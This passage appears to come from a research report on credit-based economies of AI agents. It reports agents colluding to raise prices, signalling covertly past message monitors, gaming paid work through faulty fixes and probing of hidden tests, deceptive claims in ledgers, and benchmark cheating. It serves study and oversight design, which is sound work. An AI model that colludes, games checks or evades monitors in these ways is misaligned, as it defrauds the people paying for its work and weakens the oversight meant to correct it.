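New sellers also need enough work to cover their running costs. If A and B split one bug fix a round at 10 credits, each makes 4 before paying 3 to run. With a third seller, each makes 2.7, so all three slowly run out of credits even while they overcharge the buyer. The operator therefore needs to add work when it adds sellers.

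Mixing models looks less promising. In the market with fines, ungoverned pairs of different models averaged a collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. In the auction, the average price was 89.4 with a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, 91.4 with only GPT-4.1 and 88.6 with only Claude. Mixing can also reduce useful trade. In Diagon, agents that could recognize other models mostly stopped dealing with them.

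Rotating partners makes collusion harder to sustain because it lowers the chance that colluders will work together again. If the operator permanently separates a pair with probability 0.7 after each round, the chance of another round together is 0.3. That is below the 0.43 that A and B need to keep the bug-fix price at 10. Taking turns at the Energy Society's questions, which is useful, needs only 0.2 and could survive. Raising the separation probability to 0.9 would cut the chance of another round to 0.1, too low for either arrangement. These figures assume that agents weigh the future according to the theory and that nobody else punishes a cheat.

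Sealed bids make it harder for a cartel to notice undercutting. Idowu and colleagues also mention that the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding future price increases. But agents use public prices to find out which skills are scarce, and honest agents use the ledger to spot gaming. Closing private channels has a similar drawback, and it may not fully work because language models can hide messages in ordinary text. Shorter memory weakened mutual approval in one small pilot, but agents without memory also forget which tasks they keep failing.

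### Collusion that has already formed

A remedy that prevents collusion may not end collusion that is already established. The fines and the message monitoring were both in force from the first round, and the first sanction in a governed market came at around round 5 on average. Neither experiment imposed its remedy on agents that had colluded for a long time, or removed it later to see whether collusion returned.

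Cahyono's review-game experiments are the main evidence on collusion that has already formed, and they suggest that removing its cause or wiping memories works better than small penalties. An explicit agreement didn't make collusion easier to end. After the reward stopped without notice, DeepSeek and Gemini pairs kept accepting each other's work in every episode, whether or not they had openly agreed to do so.

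Replacing one partner reduces collusion somewhat. After the reward stopped, experienced agents accepted unchecked work less often when paired with a newcomer than with their old partner, by 15 percentage points for GPT-6-Luna and 44 for Gemini. The newcomers' refusals may have reminded the experienced agents of the rule.

Cahyono also took pairs that had not yet accepted together, whose verdicts had mostly been rejections, and told them that a summary was now enough. These pairs accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so the agents weren't just repeating what they had done before. An operator can therefore change a strict habit by changing the rule, but may need to do more to restore a rule that agents have learned to ignore.

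### Which remedies agents have tried to get around

Researchers have tested several remedies on language models, but mostly on agents that had no instruction or training to defeat them.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | What happens when agents adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Language-model firms, no reliable effect | Many ignored it |
| Fines with notices | Language-model firms, large effect on market division | They could respond during a run, but nobody told them to evade the rules |
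| Monitoring and short messages | Language-model sellers, lower prices | They tried one-character signals |
| Deposits and rewards for reporting | AI agents controlling machines, simulated and physical | Analysis of likely countermoves by rational agents |
| Penalties built into learning | Q-learning programs, large effect | Programs learned with the penalty in place |
| A no-regret seller | Theory only | Prices can stay high |
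| Wiping memories or repairing the channel | Language-model pairs, large effect | No test with agents that try to evade it |
| Rotating partners | Theory for prices, one-time replacement for language models | Collusion often returned while the reward continued |

Sanctions could also fail if agents can easily get new identities. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer need only change a model slightly and deploy it again. None of the experiments with language models let a fined agent return under a new identity.

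## How can people tell whether the credits still serve their purpose?

A remedy against gaming or collusion can fail unnoticed, because agents that get around it keep earning credits. The operator therefore needs a measure of the intended result that doesn't affect who earns credits and that agents can't manipulate. If that measure falls while the output that earns credits rises, the credits no longer serve their purpose.

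### Comparing paid work with an unpaid check

Suppose the software operator awards 10 credits for every closed bug report. Each week, a person outside the system picks 40 closed reports at random and tests whether the bug is gone. The results don't affect anyone's credits, and no agent sees them.

| Week | Reports closed | Credits paid | Sampled fixes that work | Estimated working fixes | Working fixes per 100 credits |
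|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 36 of 40 | 90 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 120 | 1,200 | 34 of 40 | 102 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 1,500 | 28 of 40 | 105 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 180 | 1,800 | 22 of 40 | 99 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 18 of 40 | 90 | 4.5 |

The number of paid fixes doubles in five weeks, but the operator still gets 90 working fixes a week, now for twice the credits. Faulty fixes rise from 10 a week to about 110.

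If 90% of fixes still worked, the operator would see 34 or fewer good ones in about one week out of five, so the week 2 result could easily be chance. The operator would see 28 or fewer in under one week out of a thousand, so by week 3 the share of fixes that work has almost certainly fallen.

Such a gap can open even if no agent is trying to cheat. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. In one market, agents earned 100 credits for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 credit per token they generated. The system replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were altered copies of profitable agents' prompts. The agents had no memory and didn't know how they were paid, so they couldn't plan to exploit the rule.

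Over ten runs, average token use fell from 309 to 160, which the charge encouraged, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 37% to 10%. Agents still answered every question, so the credits paid per correct answer rose from about 270 to 1,000. An operator who tracked only the number of answers and token use would have thought the market was becoming more efficient.

### Keeping the check out of reach

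In software, the check that earns no credits can be a set of hidden tests. *SpecBench* (2026) found that strong and weak coding models both got nearly perfect scores on tests they could see. The weaker models did much worse on hidden tests, and even the strongest did somewhat worse.

A hidden test stops being independent once agents can learn from its results. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes agents that submitted both possible answers to a hidden question and compared the scores to find out which was right. It also describes shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer, that worked as well on hidden questions as on visible ones. More questions of the same kind won't expose these shortcuts. If the operator awards credits for software that passes tests, a better check is to have someone use it.

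Failing a hidden test doesn't prove that an agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (2025) notes that a solution may fail because the original tests didn't cover some behavior. It also found cheating by agents that still failed some visible tests, so checking only perfect scores would miss some cheating. Someone should examine the failed samples before deciding whether to change the tests, the issuance rule or the agent.

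### What the ledger can show

The most basic ledger check is that, for every agent,

closing balance = opening balance + credits issued + transfers received − transfers sent − running costs.

Regmi and colleagues checked each agent's balance against its own transactions, which catches errors that a check of the total would miss. If a fault moves 5 credits from A to B without recording a transfer, the total is still right, but neither agent's balance matches its transactions. They also compared token counts from two separate records. The counts differed in 18 of the 91 runs, all using the same model, because one record left out that model's garbled outputs. In a society that charges for tokens, an error like that would let some agents use some of their tokens for free.

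To catch credits awarded for made-up work, the operator also has to check each award against evidence outside the ledger, such as the finished job and its test result.

Transfers need a different check. Suppose A pays B 10 credits, B pays C 10 and C pays A 10. The ledger shows 30 credits of trade, but every balance is unchanged. The agents may be trying to look like busy, trusted traders, or they may have done useful work for one another, so the operator needs to find out what each payment bought. Akkil and colleagues treat a high rate of transfers as one sign of a healthy economy, but two agents could raise it by passing the same credit back and forth.

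### Why the Gini coefficient can mislead

The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated credits are. For n agents with balances x₁ to xₙ and an average balance of m, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m).

In a small society, one payment can change the Gini coefficient a lot. If ten agents hold 3 credits each, the coefficient is 0, and a 10-credit grant to one of them raises it to 0.23. In a society of 100 agents, the same grant would raise it to only 0.03. Akkil and colleagues warn that their own figures, which come from worlds of at most ten agents, are unstable in this way.

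Measuring inequality only among surviving agents can hide most of it. Suppose three agents hold 10 credits each and seven have run out and stopped. The Gini coefficient is 0 for the survivors and 0.70 for all ten. If the seven dead agents in Emergence World's mixed town held nothing, counting them would raise its coefficient from 0.59 to 0.88.

A low coefficient doesn't mean the credits are working, because ten agents that all delete tests at the same rate would have equal balances. Concentration is most useful for helping the operator decide which accounts to examine first.

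### Checking automated flags against the ledger

Akkil and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to flag deception in all 70,489 logged actions, which it read in batches of 50. The table compares its flags with the ledger and other records.

| World | Flags | Confirmed | False | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

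Only 21 of these 52 flags proved correct. Some of the mistaken flags were on accurate accusations. One Gemini agent complained that another had stolen 5 credits and set a fire. The records confirmed this, but the model flagged the complaint as a fabrication. An operator who fined every flagged agent would punish some for reporting real offences. Other mistaken flags were on open offers to buy votes, which may break a rule but aren't lies.

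The flags were much more reliable in the Claude world, where none of the 29 was false. Most of them concerned claims of poverty, which can be checked against the ledger. Flags are therefore most useful for claims that a record can confirm or refute.

Nobody knows how many lies the model missed. It caught every punch, theft and act of arson, but those are easy to recognize from the tool's name. It received only the first 300 characters of each action's details, and it skipped up to 200 actions in both the Claude and Grok worlds because requests failed.

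*DecepEval* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Its judge may call something deception only if the agent stated the opposite of a fact it had received, reported success after seeing a failure, or claimed to have completed something it hadn't verified. In Emergence World, this rule might clear the agent that mentioned the nonexistent Lux, but Genome's false claim to have paid would probably still count as deception if Genome had received the error message. The rule can't establish whether an agent overlooked a message, but it does require evidence that there was one.

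### Comparing what agents say with what they do

Reading messages is an even less reliable way to find collusion, because agents may make plans they don't carry out. *Colosseum* measures both messages and actions in cooperative tasks. In one task, agents choose software tickets, and the group's score rises when they complete more tickets, especially urgent ones. The score falls when agents take unsuitable tickets or choose the same one.

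An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected group. If each of the others missed out on 4 points and each suspect missed out on 1, the coalition advantage is 3. Separately, a language model scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. Across 19 models, the message score rose by an average of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on actions. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as would be expected by chance alone.

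One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain over 50 runs. The researchers had picked it because it seemed to collude in the first test, so they treat this result as exploratory.

Even the rise in collusive talk may be partly harmless. In one example, an agent privately claims a task that suits it and proposes avoiding duplicates, which is what the operator wants. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, so giving the comparison group an extra public channel would show whether secrecy made the difference.

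When told to maximize their joint reward, pairs gained a larger coalition advantage in 15 of 19 models. Some agents still colluded only in their messages. Kimi-K2 agents, for example, planned together but passed up better tasks, even when they could choose first. Other pairs gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, so an operator who reads only messages would miss them while catching agents whose collusion failed.

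Auditing the private channel helped against agents that had been told to collude. A monitor read their messages and posted any deals it found on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, this cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

*Colosseum*'s measure of collusion requires a known group objective and a suspected group, but a society of agents that uses credits may have neither. Without a suspected group, people might have to test every pair of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about two pairs even if no agents were colluding.

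### Testing a credit system before using it

An operator can look for many of these problems before the credits matter. The most informative test is to run the same task with and without credits. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a similar test by adding a version with no payments, in which the system replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs this could be chance. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, it rose from 37% to 94%. About half of the market's improvement may therefore have come from the way the system rewrote prompts rather than from the payments.

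Each version of the credit system needs many test runs. If a system goes wrong in one run out of ten, there is a 35% chance that ten test runs will all go well. Adding more agents to each run doesn't solve this, because agents in the same run influence or descend from one another. The tests should also include the mixture of models that the operator expects to use, since Grok's agents behaved very differently when mixed with other models.

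To see whether agents cheat, the operator also needs to give them a chance to do so, such as a test they could delete, a reviewer that approves everything, or a writable copy of the ledger with no real credits in it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gave the tasks to seven frontier agents. Its judges found cheating in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt stressing valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid.

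The operator should decide beforehand what counts as cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts a solution as a hack if it scores above one threshold on the measure that earns reward and below another on the true measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says a report on such behavior should also include the number of independent runs, whether agents could inspect the tests, and whether the behavior continues after the loophole is closed.

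A test that is too simple can miss a fault. Regmi and colleagues first tried one of their models with three tools and no randomness, and the model called the tools correctly every time. With the full set of 19 tools, the same model made errors that had not appeared in the smaller test.

### Do the first days predict the outcome?

Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could predict how a society will turn out, because their five worlds had clearly diverged within a week. Such predictions would be very useful to an operator, but the evidence is weak. The published figures come from one run per world, and nobody tested predictions on new runs. The Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds had also died out within the week, so their early data included the outcome.

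Akkil and colleagues saw the same broad pattern when they repeated each world, so the choice of model, which the operator knows before the first day, may predict the outcome as well as early behavior does. To show that early behavior improves the prediction, researchers would need runs of the same model that end differently.

Some problems and trends also appeared late. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude world for the first nine days but had flagged 29 actions by the end. In Regmi and colleagues' longest run, inequality rose slightly in the first two weeks, then fell sharply by week 10. The correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 and 0.752 after 26, although only four runs lasted 12 weeks and only one lasted 26.

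A collapse may give no warning. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes agents sharing a fishery that took almost exactly half the fish, the sustainable share, in ordinary rounds, then took nearly all of them in a single round. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty partway through a long research task was of limited use for predicting failure, partly because agents change course.

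Researchers could test early warning properly by using the method in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studied collapses in the training of single agents. It set a warning rule using four collapses and applied the unchanged rule to other runs. The rule flagged all three new collapses 13 to 73 training steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Three collapses is a very small sample, and nobody has published a similar test for a credit society.

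### When a person should step in

The checks have to continue for as long as the society runs, because a good first week is weak evidence that the credits will keep serving their purpose. The operator should set the limits in advance, because bad results are easier to explain away once output is rising.

In the bug-fixing example, the operator could stop payments whenever fewer than 32 of the 40 sampled fixes work. If the true success rate stayed at 90%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 65 weeks. If the rate fell to 70%, the rule would detect the drop in the first week about nine times out of ten.

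| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An account doesn't add up, or an agent writes to the ledger | Software freezes transfers until a person finds the cause |
| Sampled quality falls below the limit | Software stops paying for that kind of work, and a person examines the failures |
| Paid output suddenly jumps | A person checks a sample before more credits go out |
| An agent reports gaming | A person reads the report promptly and checks the evidence |
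| Agents vote to change the issuance rule or delete an agent | The change waits for a person's approval |
| Credits concentrate, payments circle or a message looks suspicious | A person investigates before anyone is penalized |

In the most serious cases, software has to pause payments automatically because people may be too slow. DeepMind's agents filled their library with false proofs before anyone read the warnings. A person should decide when payments can restart. If agents pay to run, the operator should also suspend those charges during the investigation, or honest agents may run out of credits.
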